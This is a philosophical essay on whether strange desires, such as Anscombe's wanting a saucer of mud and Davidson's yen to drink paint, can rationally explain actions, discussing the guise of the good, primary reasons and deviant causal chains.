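# Strange desires as rational explanations of action

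## Explaining an action by what the agent wanted

People usually explain what someone did by saying what she wanted. In the philosophy of action, this counts as a rational explanation if it shows what counted in favour of the action from the agent's own point of view. The explanation can succeed even if the action was foolish or wicked. Most such explanations are easy to give, but when someone wants something very odd, it can be hard to tell whether the desire explains the behaviour or only redescribes it. Philosophers have worked on these hard cases since the 1950s, when Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) made intentional action central to the subject. The same difficulty arises when someone has to say what, if anything, a patient, a small child or a computer program wants.

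Suppose a woman crosses the road because she wants coffee and believes that the café is on the other side. Neither the desire nor the belief explains the crossing alone. If she had wanted coffee but thought the café was on her own side, she would have stayed there, and knowing where the café was would have given her no reason to cross if she wanted nothing from it. Together, the desire and the belief explain the crossing by showing that she saw it as a way to get coffee. This explanation holds even if the café closed last month, because she acted on what she believed.

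Philosophers call this the belief-desire model. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* describes its general form, in which only a desire for some outcome, combined with a belief that the action will secure it, can motivate a person to act. The philosopher Donald Davidson defended an influential version in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), he called the desire and the belief together the agent's "primary reason" and held that this pair causes the action. He replaced "desire" with the broader term "pro attitude", which also covers urges, values and felt duties.

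Such an explanation may fit an action under one description but not under another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells Davidson's example of someone who flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and so alerts a burglar. On the view Davidson shared with Anscombe, these are four descriptions of one action. A desire for light explains why the person flipped the switch, but it does not give the person's reason for alerting the burglar, which the person did not mean to do. Much apparent strangeness disappears once an observer finds the right description. A man walking backwards down the street looks odd until one sees that he is watching the toddler following him.

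Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, points out that the model identifies a desire only by its role, which is to combine with belief and produce action, and that no particular feeling has to be present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) shows that this role is hard to define. On the simplest definition, to desire an outcome is to tend to act so as to bring it about. But a woman who stutters tends to act so as to stutter, and it does not follow that she wants to. Philosophers therefore commonly add belief to the definition, so that to desire an outcome is to tend to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to this definition too. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and the belief itself makes her prone to serve that way. She now tends to do what she believes will produce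 a double fault, but she does not desire one.

So a person can show a steady pattern of behaviour, and even know where it leads, without wanting the result. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, describe two classical views of desire. On one, to desire something is simply to be in a state that inclines one to act. On the other, which they trace back at least to Aristotle, to desire something is to evaluate it positively. On this evaluative view, the tennis player does not want to double-fault because nothing about a double fault looks good to her. It is much harder to tell whether the view is right about every desire.

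### Explaining and justifying

An agent's beliefs and desires can explain an action without justifying it. An older entry on the same subject, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, describes a man called Galahad who is busy with something wholly pointless. He thinks it is an effective means to his ends, but it isn't, and the ends are indefensible anyway. His beliefs and desires still explain why he does it, even though nothing justifies it.

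Philosophers distinguish a normative reason, which is a good reason to act, from a motivating reason, which is the reason for which someone in fact acted. The two can differ even when the agent does the right thing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a tax on sugary drinks will reduce obesity in children, which is a good reason for a Chancellor to introduce it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce it only because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, in which case the reduction in obesity does not explain her action.

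There are also facts that explain an action even though the agent never saw them as favouring it. In *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions*, Alvarez (2008) describes Fred, who gives much of his money to charity because he is generous. His generosity explains the gifts, but he doesn't have it in mind when he decides to give. He is presumably thinking of something about the people who need the money. A true explanation of why a person acted can therefore leave out what she saw in acting, which a rational explanation has to include.

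Alvarez goes further and denies that a desire is normally any part of the reason for which someone acts. On her account, the woman's reason for crossing the road was that the café was over there, and that fact could move her only if she wanted coffee. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume count the desire as part of the reason. This disagreement hardly matters in the coffee case, because Alvarez agrees that the desire is part of the explanation. It matters more when the desire is strange, because if someone's reason lies in what she sees in the action, then a person who sees nothing in it has no reason to act, however badly she wants to.

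### The wide and the narrow sense of "want"

Most people who go to the dentist want to go in one sense but not in another. Alvarez uses this example to distinguish a weak sense of "want" from a strong one, though "wide" and "narrow" are perhaps clearer names. In the wide sense, a person wants to do whatever she does intentionally, whether for pleasure, out of duty or from fear. In the narrow sense, she wants something only if she feels some attraction to it. "She didn't want to go, she had to" is true in the narrow sense and false in the wide one. The distinction helps explain how people can deny that someone has a desire when, according to *How verbal reports of desire may mislead*, they know she has it.

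The wide sense makes the belief-desire model easy to defend, because there will always be a desire to cite. But if everyone who does a thing intentionally wants, in the wide sense, to do it, then "he did it because he wanted to" adds almost nothing to "he did it intentionally". "She crossed the road because she wanted coffee" is more informative. She wanted something other than to cross the road, and a belief connected that desire to the crossing, so a listener learns something about the crossing that was not already in its description.

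Thomas Nagel drew a stronger conclusion in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), in a passage that Pigden quotes and attacks in *A Niggle at Nagel*. Nagel wrote that when someone intentionally pursues a goal, it becomes "ipso facto appropriate to ascribe to him a desire for that goal". The desire follows logically from the pursuit. This does not show that the desire is a separate state that helped cause the pursuit; the thought that the action would promote his future happiness might have moved him by itself. Philippa Foot endorsed the argument and compared the desire to the "want" in "I want to", where the word implies only that the speaker acts intentionally.

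Pigden thinks the argument proves far less than its many admirers suppose, and proves even that much only if our ordinary notion of wanting is not causal. He believes it is causal, so that when we infer a desire from someone's pursuit of a goal, we infer one of the causes of the pursuit. He may well be right, but that would do little to make "he wanted to" a better explanation of a strange action. Even if a real state of wanting caused the man to act, if all we know about that state is that it was a desire to do this very thing, we still don't know what attracted him to it.

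When people say they did something "because I wanted to", the answer is usually informative, and Alvarez sets out what it can mean. Someone who gives this answer when asked why she sold her car probably had a reason that she doesn't want to share. If Andrew says he returned some stolen property because he wanted to, he may mean that nobody forced him. He may mean that he had no ulterior motive, such as staying out of jail, and returned it because he thought it was the decent thing to do. Or he may mean that he simply felt like it. The wanting itself explains the action only on this last reading. Alvarez holds, though other philosophers disagree, that Andrew's impulse is then the reason *why* he returned the property, but that he did not return it *for* a reason.

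Alvarez's hardest case is that of someone at a lecture who has a persistent desire to remove a loose thread from the jacket of the stranger in front. She decides against it, finds that she can think of nothing else, and finally plucks it off. Alvarez says her reason was that she would then be able to concentrate on the lecture, not just that she very much wanted to remove the thread. A strong desire to do something does not by itself make doing it desirable. This explanation works for the listener because she weighed the matter and came to see some use in giving way, but it does not apply to someone who plucks the thread without thinking. Alvarez would say that this second person acted for no reason, while a philosopher who accepts bare urges as reasons would say that the urge itself was her reason.

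### Lasting desires and passing ones, means and ends

A desire, however long it lasts, is "occurrent" while it plays a part in someone's mental life and "standing" while it does not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, Ben wants new skates for two or three months before he gets a pair. His desire is standing for most of that time, while he thinks about other things, and occurrent when it turns his thoughts to skates or leads him into a shop. Some philosophers count only occurrent desires as real ones and regard the rest as dispositions to form desires. The entry replies that standing desires are useful in explanations. For example, Nora is delighted to notice a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen because she has a standing desire to try new kinds of tea.

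A lasting desire like Nora's explains many things she does and feels, so an observer has many chances to find out if she doesn't really have it. A whim that leads to one action and then disappears is harder to check, because often the only evidence for it is the action it is supposed to explain and whatever the agent says afterwards. Everyone has whims, but with so little evidence to check them against, they are easy to invent.

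The other distinction is between wanting something as a means, which philosophers call an instrumental desire, and wanting it at least partly for its own sake, which they call an intrinsic desire. The woman's desire to cross the road is instrumental, because she wants to cross only to get to the coffee. Many desires are both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. The entry calls an in-between kind a "realizer" desire. For example, someone who wants to be a tolerant person, and therefore wants not to yell at the drunk under her window, sees keeping quiet as an instance of tolerance rather than a step towards it.

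When a strange action is a means to something else, we can usually make sense of it by learning what the agent believes. For example, a man buries his telephone in a bowl of uncooked rice. He has dropped it in the bath, he thinks that rice draws out water, and he wants a telephone that works. Once we know this, his action is no longer puzzling, even if we doubt his method. But learning about another belief doesn't help in this way when the person wants the strange thing for its own sake. If asked what it is for, he can only repeat what he is doing. The explanation is then only that he wanted to do it, which we already knew in the wide sense of "want".

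### Three ways in which a desire can be odd

"Odd" covers at least three different complaints about a desire, and it helps to keep them apart.

- The object is unusual: a man spends his holidays photographing roundabouts, because he would like to have a picture of every one in the county.
- No point can be seen in it: a woman wants her shoes to face north at night, and when a friend asks what appeals to her about that, she can think of nothing.
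- The agent disowns it: a man keeps wanting to read his former wife's messages, and wishes that he had no such desire.

We may be able to understand a desire even when its object is unusual. A man who photographs roundabouts can explain that he wants to complete a set, as plenty of people do. He is odd mostly because few people want pictures of roundabouts.

The shoes are a different case. The woman may see a point that her friend misses and that she cannot put into words, or she may be as baffled as her friend. An action is "intelligible" if one can see its point, but philosophers disagree about whether the agent must see it or whether it is enough that an observer can.

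The desire to read the messages, by contrast, is easy to understand. Curiosity and jealousy are common, and the man knows what draws him, but he is troubled by having the desire. Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire, and he distinguished acting on a desire one identifies with from merely being moved by one. If the man gives in and reads the messages, we can see what attracted him and still wonder whether we have explained his action by a desire he identifies with or only by one he was trying to resist.

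"He wanted to" may need something added before it explains a strange action. Anscombe argued that the agent must see some good in what he wants, a thesis that philosophers call the guise of the good. On another view, close to Davidson's, any urge is enough if it combines with a belief to cause the action. Or the desire may have to belong to a standing interest, a lasting concern that shapes many of the person's choices. It may instead be enough that the agent occupies a role, such as sentry or judge, whose rules give him reasons he would not otherwise have. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance suggests that we may attribute a desire to something whenever treating it as a rational agent lets us predict what it will do. Some strange behaviour may be explained by an emotion, an illness or a habit rather than by what the person wanted.

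## A saucer of mud and whether we must see good in what we want

For readers who think that a person can want anything at all, Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagines a man who tells a stranger that he wants a saucer of mud. The stranger asks what for, and the man replies that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. Anscombe expected a stranger who took the man seriously to keep asking what attracted him. Perhaps the mud is a symbol of something, or he finds it delightful, or he would simply like to have something to call his own. Any of these answers would do. But she calls it "fair nonsense" if the man rejects them all and replies that he has no need to say what is desirable about mud, since philosophers have taught that anything can be an object of desire.

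The example supports the guise of the good, a thesis that goes back to medieval philosophy. Platts points out in *The Object of Desire* that Davidson found "an air of self-evidence" in Aquinas's view that people act intentionally in the light of some imagined good, even though Davidson's own "pro attitudes" include mere urges.

### The "Why?" question and where it stops

Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The question does not apply if the person can truthfully say "I didn't know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary, like the jerk of a leg as one falls asleep. It still applies if the person answers "for no particular reason", just as "How much money have you got?" still applies to someone who answers "none".

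Usually, though, there is a reason, and one answer invites another question. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply with poisoned water, and fills it to kill the people inside. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares these descriptions to nested dolls and asks what happens when we reach the outermost one. His own example is a person standing in a row of people at an amusement park. She is queuing to buy a ticket so that she can ride the roller coaster. If someone asks why she wants to ride it, she says that it's fun. She has then said what she sees in the ride, rather than naming something further that she will do after it. Anscombe calls this a desirability characterization.

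After such an answer, it makes no sense to ask for a further reason to want the thing. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, imagines a farmer who is going to market to buy a Jersey cow, because any farm like his could do with one. We can ask why his farm could do with a Jersey cow, but it would be absurd to ask what he wants a thing he could do with *for*. Likewise, someone who asks why anybody would want to have fun has not understood the answer. Other questions remain open, as Millgram notes. We can ask the woman in the queue what is fun about a roller coaster, and if she says it is thrilling, we can ask what sort of thrill it is. She will be telling us more about the same attraction, without naming anything further she hopes to get from it.

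### The argument step by step

In sections 37 to 40 of the book, Anscombe moves between examples, Aristotle and remarks about language. Her argument can be set out like this:

1. When someone acts for a reason, her reasoning starts from something she wants, and she sees the action as a way of getting it.
2. Whatever she wants, we can ask what she wants it for, or what is good about it.
3. She may answer by naming something else that she wants, but we can then ask the same about that, and her answers have to stop somewhere.
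4. They cannot stop at "I just want it", because we would then have no idea what her wanting the thing, or her having it, amounted to.
5. They can stop at a description that shows what is desirable about the thing, for example that it is pleasant or that it befits someone in her position, because "What for?" then has nothing left to ask about.
6. Someone who wants a thing under a description of that kind sees it as good in some respect.
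7. So whoever wants something, in the sense of "want" that matters to reasons for acting, sees it as good in some respect.

Step 3 does not imply that everyone's answers stop at the same place. Anscombe criticizes Aristotle's argument for a single final end because every chain of reasons may have an end without all the chains having the same one.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, for which she offers a second example. Someone says, unprompted, that he wants a pin, though not for anything. We give him one. He smiles, says that his want is satisfied, puts the pin down and forgets about it. Nothing he has said or done settles whether he wanted a pin or wanted to see if we would take the trouble to fetch one. If he had carried the pin everywhere afterwards, as some men carry a stick, and had told us that he felt uncomfortable without it, we could have said that he really did want it, but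 he would then also have told us what he saw in having it.

Millgram finds a different argument for the same conclusion in Anscombe's discussion of Aristotle. Aristotle sets out practical reasoning as premises, such as "Dry food is good for men" and "Here is some dry food", after which the man eats. The first premise has to mention something the man wants. But "I want dry food" is not a premise, because he is thinking about the food and not about his own state of mind. So the premise itself has to present the food favourably, or he would have no more reason to eat it than to walk past. This argument is probably better than the one about the pin, but it applies only to people who are reasoning their way to an action.

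Gosling has an awkward case even for them. A man on holiday is looking round a small town for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. When someone asks him what the good of breakfast is, he is surprised, because he has never thought about it. He can agree that breakfast is enjoyable and keeps one going through the morning, but he didn't go out for either of those reasons. He just always has breakfast. Anscombe can't say that he acted for no particular reason, since he reasoned from wanting breakfast to looking for a restaurant. And if "it's breakfast" counts as a desirability characterization, it will be hard to deny that "it's lunch" and "it's tea" do too.

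The man would agree, if asked, that breakfast is good, but as Gosling warns, this doesn't show that he saw it as good when he wanted it. Suppose I stretch up on my toes just to see if I can reach a spot on the wall, and feel a pleasant tingle that I didn't expect. The tingle was not what I saw in stretching, however readily I mention it afterwards. A defender of the view that we must see good in what we want, who counts every merit the agent might later accept, will never find a counterexample but will no longer be describing what moved the agent. It seems better to admit that a habit can sometimes supply the end of someone's reasoning. Habit can't explain the man who wants a saucer of mud, though, because nobody is in the habit of having mud.

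### How little the thesis asks for

The thesis is easier to accept once we see how weak it is, since the good that a person sees need not be moral. Anscombe gives the example of a Nazi who thinks that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. By saying that it befits him, he has told us what he sees in doing it, and there is no further "What for?" to answer. We can still condemn him and attack his reasoning.

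The good can take many forms, and it doesn't have to be important or outweigh the drawbacks. It is enough that the man with the pin feels more comfortable carrying it. In Gosling's example, someone may order lobster because it is tasty, even though he knows it will give him indigestion. He may also see that it is tasty and not want it. Anscombe held that a person who wants something must see some good in it, but not that a person must want everything she sees some good in.

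The good can also be imaginary. Anscombe compares wanting with judging. To judge that something is so is to take it to be true, but people often judge falsely. Similarly, a man may want mud for his rash because he wrongly thinks it will cure him. *On Desiring the Desirable* (Bond, 1981) singles out a limit that Anscombe sets on such mistakes. The man can be wrong that the mud has a certain good quality, but that quality must really be "one of the many forms of good", as health is. If he said he wanted the mud because it was on the left-hand side of the road, he would be right about where it was but would not have told us what was good about it.

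This requirement is so weak that almost anyone who asks for mud will meet it. He may like the feel of it, or it may come from the river where he learned to swim. Anscombe's man is strange because he rejects every answer of this sort.

Frey (2023) defends a more demanding reading, on which a person's knowledge of what she is doing is the same as her knowledge of the supposed good of doing it. The man himself must therefore see some good in fetching mud, and it isn't enough that an observer can think of some. The reading also implies that if he sees none, he does not properly know what he is doing. That is hard to believe of someone who is walking to the riverbank with an empty saucer and could tell anyone who asked that he was going to fill it with mud.

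### Are the man's words nonsense?

In *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, Lenman (2005) argues that the example gets much of its force from grammar. We usually say what we want by naming a thing, and leave the listener to work out what we want to do with it. Somebody who says "I want a fish" in a restaurant wants to eat one, while somebody who says it on a riverbank with a rod wants to catch one. Listeners can tell because they know what people generally do with fish. They don't know what people do with saucers of mud, so "I want a saucer of mud" puzzles them. If the man says instead that he wants someone to bring him a saucer of mud and place it in his hands, we think him weird because we know exactly what he wants.

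Lenman therefore separates two ways of failing to understand a desire. We may fail to see why anyone would want such a thing, as we might with a passenger who asks for the most uncomfortable seat on the plane. Or we may be unable to tell what the person wants. It is fair to speak of nonsense only in the second case, which no longer applies once the man has said exactly what he wants.

This seems right, and Anscombe had already said something close to it. Earlier in the book she considers a man who hunts out all the green books in his house, spreads them carefully on the roof, and says that he did it for no particular reason. She denies that his answer makes sense, but explains that by this she means "we cannot understand the man who says it". His words are good English, but we can't see what he could mean by saying them in that situation. If she had said only this about the mud, Lenman would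 have little to object to. But she also says that to "merely want" a thing, without any characterization of it, is to deprive the word "want" of sense, and her examples don't show that. The pin raises a doubt about *which* of two things the man wanted, and he could settle this by telling us in enough detail what would satisfy him, without telling us what was good about it.

So the argument shows that we cannot see why the man wants mud, but not that we cannot understand what he is said to want. This smaller result still matters a good deal to rational explanation. If we know that the man wants to hold a saucer of mud, we can predict that he will hold out his hands when somebody brings one, but we still have no idea what, for him, counted in favour of holding it.

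On Lenman's own account, a single desire looks senseless when it is cut off from everything else the person wants, and we understand people through large and stable patterns of desire. He thinks talk of what is desirable about a thing grows out of these patterns, so values are "the children rather than the parents" of our habits of wanting and liking. Anscombe denied that the desire for the pin is puzzling merely because people don't usually want pins in this way, but Lenman replies that nothing in her discussion rules out that explanation. Both accounts predict that the mud will baffle us, so we can't use our bafflement to decide which is correct.

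Warren Quinn used Anscombe's idea to argue that a bare urge gives a person no reason to act. Kieran Setiya has objected that someone can act for a reason without seeing any good in the action. Donald Bruckner has adapted Anscombe's idea to the question of which desires it is good for us to satisfy.

Platts describes a position between understanding a desire and being baffled by it. An outsider goes to live in a community and joins in a ritual that he can't make sense of, such as gnawing the bones of the dead or polishing the car on a Sunday. After a while he notices that he wants to do it himself. He sees the ritual as somehow desirable but can't yet say how. Platts thinks that the outsider has understood something, even though he is now puzzled by himself as well as by his neighbours, and that many of us are in this position with our own desires. If so, a person may see something in what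 he wants without being able to say what it is. A man who can only repeat that he wants the mud may therefore still see something in it, and we might need to live with him for some time to find out whether he does.

### Foot and the special background

Philippa Foot's "Moral Beliefs" (1958) helps to explain why someone can't meet Anscombe's requirement just by saying that the mud is good because it is mud. Foot was arguing against philosophers who thought that a person could call anything good, as long as he commended it and chose accordingly. She considered someone who says that clasping the hands three times in an hour is a good action. We can't make sense of this claim as it stands. The clasping needs a special background before it can count as good. For example, it might be an exercise for a patient recovering from a stroke, or a signal to a friend in the next cell.

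She made a similar point about pride. A man can't be proud of the sky, however strong his feeling when he looks at it, because he must think of what he is proud of as in some way his own and as some sort of achievement or advantage. But he could be proud of it if he had the delusion that he had saved it from falling. So the background may consist entirely of his own false beliefs, but he can't decide for himself what counts as an achievement.

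Foot was writing about what people can call good, and Anscombe about what they can want. Together, their claims imply that the man with the saucer needs a background too, and that he can't supply one just by calling mud "good". It also matters who knows the background. Suppose the stroke patient has forgotten what her exercise is for, and clasps her hands because the nurse told her to. The nurse sees the point of the movement, and so might a visitor, but strengthening her grip is no longer the patient's reason for doing it. An explanation of why she clasps her hands should instead mention that she is following the nurse's advice.

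### Wanting what one sees as bad or worthless

Michael Stocker attacked the guise of the good in "Desiring the Bad" (1979). He thought philosophers had tied wanting something much too closely to judging it good, and had ignored how mood, energy and interest affect people. Someone who is exhausted, depressed or in despair may see as clearly as ever what would be worth doing, but have no desire to do it. People also want things they regard as bad; a man may want to do something to somebody precisely because it will hurt them.

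Anscombe's thesis allows for the depressed person, who sees good in something but doesn't want it. He would be a counterexample only if he wanted something in which he saw no good.

The man who wants to hurt somebody is a better counterexample. Defenders of the thesis usually reply that he sees the harm as bad for his victim but good in some other respect. He thinks the victim deserves it, if he is taking revenge, or expects to enjoy it, if he is cruel. Both explanations are often true, and Anscombe herself says that the notions of good and harm are involved in motives like revenge. But there may be spiteful acts that neither explanation fits.

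David Velleman cast doubt on this kind of reply in "The Guise of the Good" (1992). Anscombe had discussed the line Milton gives to Satan, "Evil be thou my good". She thought one could ask Satan what was good about its being evil, and that he might answer that choosing evil kept his will free and unsubmissive. Velleman objected that a Satan who gives this answer is no longer satanic, because he is pursuing something good, like everyone else, and merely has unusual ideas about where to find it. In real perversity, on Velleman's view, a person full of despair or self-disgust can be drawn to something *because* it seems to her worthless or bad.

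A woman in a mood like that might smash the plates she inherited from her grandmother. A defender might say that she saw some good in the relief, or in defying her own better judgement. She may have, but the relief counts only if it was part of what drew her to smash them, and not just something that happened afterwards, like Gosling's tingle. If she says that she wanted to ruin something she loved, and that even then she saw nothing good in it, the defender can insist that she is wrong about herself. But if he says this about every such case, "she saw some good in it" is as uninformative as "she wanted to" in the sense that applies to everything anyone does on purpose.

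Velleman also explained where he thought the thesis goes wrong. Anscombe's comparison with judging suggests that wanting aims at the good as judging aims at the true. Velleman agreed that someone who believes a thing takes it to be true and is trying to get the truth right. But he argued that someone who wants a thing takes it as something *to be brought about*, which is different from taking it to be good. The wanting goes wrong if the thing is already so or can't be attained, but not because the thing is bad. If he is right, a person who wants something bad may be unwise or wicked but has made no mistake about what wanting is.

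That diagnosis is plausible as an account of desire in general, but it is compatible with part of Anscombe's point. Even if the woman saw no good in smashing the plates, she does not baffle us as the man with the mud does, because she can explain that the plates were precious and she wanted to ruin something precious. Perhaps, then, a person who acts for a reason must be drawn by something about the action that she could mention, even if she doesn't see it as good. The man with the saucer does not meet even this weaker condition, because he can't mention anything that draws him to the mud.

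### Animals and infants

It is hard to believe that a dog that wants a bone, or a baby that wants a spoon, thinks of it as good. Velleman made the point about young children, who want things long before they have any idea of what it is for something to be worth wanting. If wanting something required judging it good, these children couldn't want anything.

Anscombe thought that babies and animals do want things. She wrote that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get, and she ascribed intentions to animals. Some defenders of the guise of the good answer the objection by weakening the sense of "see". On their view, the spoon looks attractive to the baby, much as a stick in water looks bent to someone who has never formed an opinion about it. This version covers babies, but it is a different thesis from the one in steps 1 to 7. That argument depends on what a person could say when asked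 what she wants something for, and a baby can't answer that question.

It seems better to limit the thesis to people who act for reasons and can be asked about them. Gosling reads Anscombe in roughly this way, and notes that even among adults she leaves out the person who sticks his tongue out at his hostess, or raps his knuckles on a gong, just because it occurred to him to do it. In ordinary English he plainly wanted to do it, though he had no particular reason, so the guise of the good is true of only some of what adults want.

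## The urge to drink a can of paint and desires the agent does not endorse

To explain what a pro attitude is, Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963; reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) describes a man who has had a yen all his life to drink a can of paint. The man never believes that it would be worth doing, even at the moment he gives in.

The term "pro attitude" was about thirty years old when Davidson adopted it. Wolfsdorf (2020), in *Pro-Attitude*, traces it to British philosophers of the 1930s and 1940s, who used it in their accounts of what "good" means. Davidson used it for anything that inclines a person towards actions of some kind, from a lifelong taste for loud company to a sudden desire to touch a woman's elbow. He uses the paint drinker to show that, despite the term's origin, someone can have a pro attitude towards a thing without thinking well of it.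 The man needn't believe that he ought to drink the paint, that it is worth drinking, or that drinking it is desirable all things considered.

Anscombe held that a person must see some good in what he wants, but she didn't require him to think it worth having on the whole. Davidson's paint drinker could meet this condition. He might love the smell of gloss paint, or be curious about how it feels to swallow it, and still think that drinking it would be stupid. His case challenges her view only if he sees nothing good in drinking paint. Davidson doesn't say whether he does, so let us suppose the harder case, in which he expects to hate the taste, isn't curious, and can tell us only that he has always wanted to do it.

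### The primary reason

According to Davidson, we explain an action by a reason only when we can tell what the agent found in it, even if he was mistaken about what was there. We have to say what about the action appealed to him, not just that it did. Davidson therefore proposes that whenever someone acts for a reason, he has a pro attitude towards actions with a certain property, and believes that his action, under some description, has that property. Davidson calls this pair of states the "primary reason".

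Suppose that the man takes a tin from a shelf in his garage and drinks what is in it. His primary reason can be set out like this:

1. The action to be explained, under the description that interests us, is his drinking what is in this tin.
2. He has a pro attitude, his yen, towards actions that have the property of being a drinking of a can of paint.
3. He believes that drinking what is in this tin would have that property.
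4. So the yen and the belief together are a primary reason for drinking what is in this tin.

The pro attitude in line 2 is general. Davidson points out that a want can't be directed at one particular action, because any of an indefinitely large number of actions would satisfy it. The tin next to this one would have satisfied the man just as well. The belief in line 3 can be false, like the belief that the café was open. As with the light switch, the explanation holds only under some descriptions of the action. His yen doesn't explain why he drank the last of the paint for his daughter's bedroom if he didn't know that was what the tin contained.

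None of the four lines includes approval of drinking paint, so the man who drinks it meets the definition as easily as someone who drinks water because he is thirsty. The lines explain why he drank from *that tin*, but most of us would want to know why he drank *paint*. If we describe his action as drinking a can of paint, the belief in line 3 becomes the belief that drinking a can of paint is drinking a can of paint, and the yen merely repeats the description of what he did.

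Davidson knew that explanations of this kind give very little information. They imply that the action was intentional, but otherwise tend only to rule out other attitudes, such as a sense of duty. If someone says he did something "for no reason", Davidson takes him to mean that he had no *further* reason beyond wanting to do it. On this view the paint drinker acts for a reason, while Alvarez would say that he acts for none.

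Davidson also makes the stronger claim that, with a little ingenuity, we can turn any primary reason into a short argument that the action had what Anscombe calls a desirability characteristic. He concludes that anyone who acts for a reason sees at least something in the action's favour at the time, though he admits that this is a "somewhat anaemic" kind of justification. In the harder case the justification is even weaker, because all that could be said for the action is that it was a drinking of paint. Anscombe would not have accepted "it's paint" as an answer any more than "it's mud".

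The yen is still more than a label for what the man did in his garage. Davidson compares desires with solubility. Saying that something dissolved because it was soluble explains little, because solubility is defined by a single test. A desire has other signs, including feelings and actions for which it gives no reason. Someone who has wanted to drink paint for forty years has probably felt his mouth water when a neighbour opened a tin, and has perhaps blushed when a colleague joked about it. We could therefore have had good evidence of the yen before he touched the paint. When we are told that he drank it because he wanted to, we learn that the drinking came from a desire he had had for decades, though we don't learn what attracted him.

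### Why the reason must also cause the action

A person can have a reason for doing something, do it, and yet not do it for that reason. In Davidson's example, someone is poisoning Charles, who is in pain. The poisoner wants to save Charles pain and also wants him out of the way. Each desire, with a suitable belief, makes the poisoning reasonable from his point of view. He may sincerely say that he acted out of mercy and be wrong. He can be wrong only if there is a fact about which desire he acted on. Since he had both desires, their contents don't settle which one it was.

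The same could happen in the garage. The man has his usual yen to drink paint, but a friend has also bet him fifty pounds that he won't drink a can of it, and he badly needs the money. If he drinks the paint for the money, his yen plays no part in the action, and an explanation that cites the yen is false even though everything in the four lines above is true. Davidson therefore adds a second condition, that the primary reason is the cause of the action. He thinks this is what "because" means in "he drank it because he had a yen to".

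According to *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks 2004), Davidson's main argument for this condition is that there is no real alternative. His opponents had proposed that a reason explains an action by placing it in a pattern. The philosopher A. I. Melden had discussed a driver who raises his arm at a junction. We understand him when we learn that he was signalling, because we know the rules of the road and can see that he is about to turn. Davidson agrees that this makes sense of the driver, but replies that it assumes what needs explaining. The driver might be approaching a turn and know that he ought to signal, but raise his arm to wave to a friend. The setting would be the same, but if we said he was signalling, we would be citing a reason that he had but didn't act on.

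The causal condition helps separate the reason someone acted on from the reasons he merely had, but it isn't enough to make an action intentional, as Davidson showed in "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen, and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief caused him to let go, and they would have been his reason if he had let go on purpose. But he never chose to let go, so he didn't do it intentionally.

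Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Some chains go wrong outside the agent's body. In an example that Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Here we can say that the death didn't happen in the way the gunman planned. That answer doesn't help with the climber, because in his case the chain goes wrong before he has done anything. Speaks mentions a proposal for such cases, which requires the desire to keep guiding the movement after starting it. This seems promising. A climber who let go deliberately could let the rope out slowly, or tighten his grip again if his companion found a foothold. The unnerved climber can't make such adjustments, because he isn't doing anything.

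Davidson despaired of spelling out how a desire must cause an action to be the agent's reason for it, and Speaks asks whether this leaves his "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. It does leave part of it unexplained, but we can see without a finished theory that the climber's wish does not give his reason for letting go. The same would be true of the paint drinker if the excitement of finally holding an open tin made him gasp and swallow a mouthful. His yen would have caused him to drink paint, but he would have drunk it by accident.

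### Does a desire express a judgement?

In 1963 Davidson said little about how wanting something is connected with thinking it good. He said much more in "Intending" (1978), which asks how an agent would reason if the agent had time to go through the reasoning. Suppose a cook adds sage to a stew to improve the taste. One premise is the cook's belief that adding sage will improve the taste. The other must express the cook's desire. "I want to improve the taste of the stew" only describes that desire, so Davidson suggests "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew". He then proposes that value judgements can express all pro attitudes in this way.

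If so, a value judgement can express the man's urge to drink paint. The obvious candidate is "It is desirable to drink a can of paint", but he would never say this and doesn't believe it.

Davidson has a partial reply. Someone who wants to eat something sweet can't hold that eating any sweet thing is desirable, because he would then have to conclude that eating a poisonous sweet thing was both desirable and undesirable. He can hold only that eating a thing is desirable *in so far as* it is sweet, which Davidson calls a prima facie judgement. On this account, the paint drinker needs to hold only that drinking paint is desirable in so far as it is drinking paint, which he can do while thinking it a thoroughly bad idea. In a footnote, Davidson weakens the claim again. He puts no weight on the word "judgement", and doesn't suppose that someone who wants a sweet necessarily judges that it would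 be good to eat one.

A difficulty arises when the man drinks the paint. Davidson holds that a prima facie judgement can't be tied directly to an action, because it isn't reasonable to do something merely because it has one attractive feature. An intentional action corresponds instead to an unconditional judgement, "This action is desirable", or perhaps simply is that judgement. But the man in Davidson's 1963 example doesn't believe that drinking paint is worth doing, even when he yields to the urge.

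The two essays can be made consistent. To explain how people can act against their better judgement, Davidson had argued in 1969 that a verdict based on everything a person knows doesn't logically commit him to the matching unconditional judgement. So we can take "not worth doing" as the paint drinker's verdict on all the considerations, and suppose that he nevertheless judges unconditionally that this act of drinking is desirable. But "desirable" then no longer expresses an opinion he would recognize as his own, and seems to mean only that he drank the paint on purpose.

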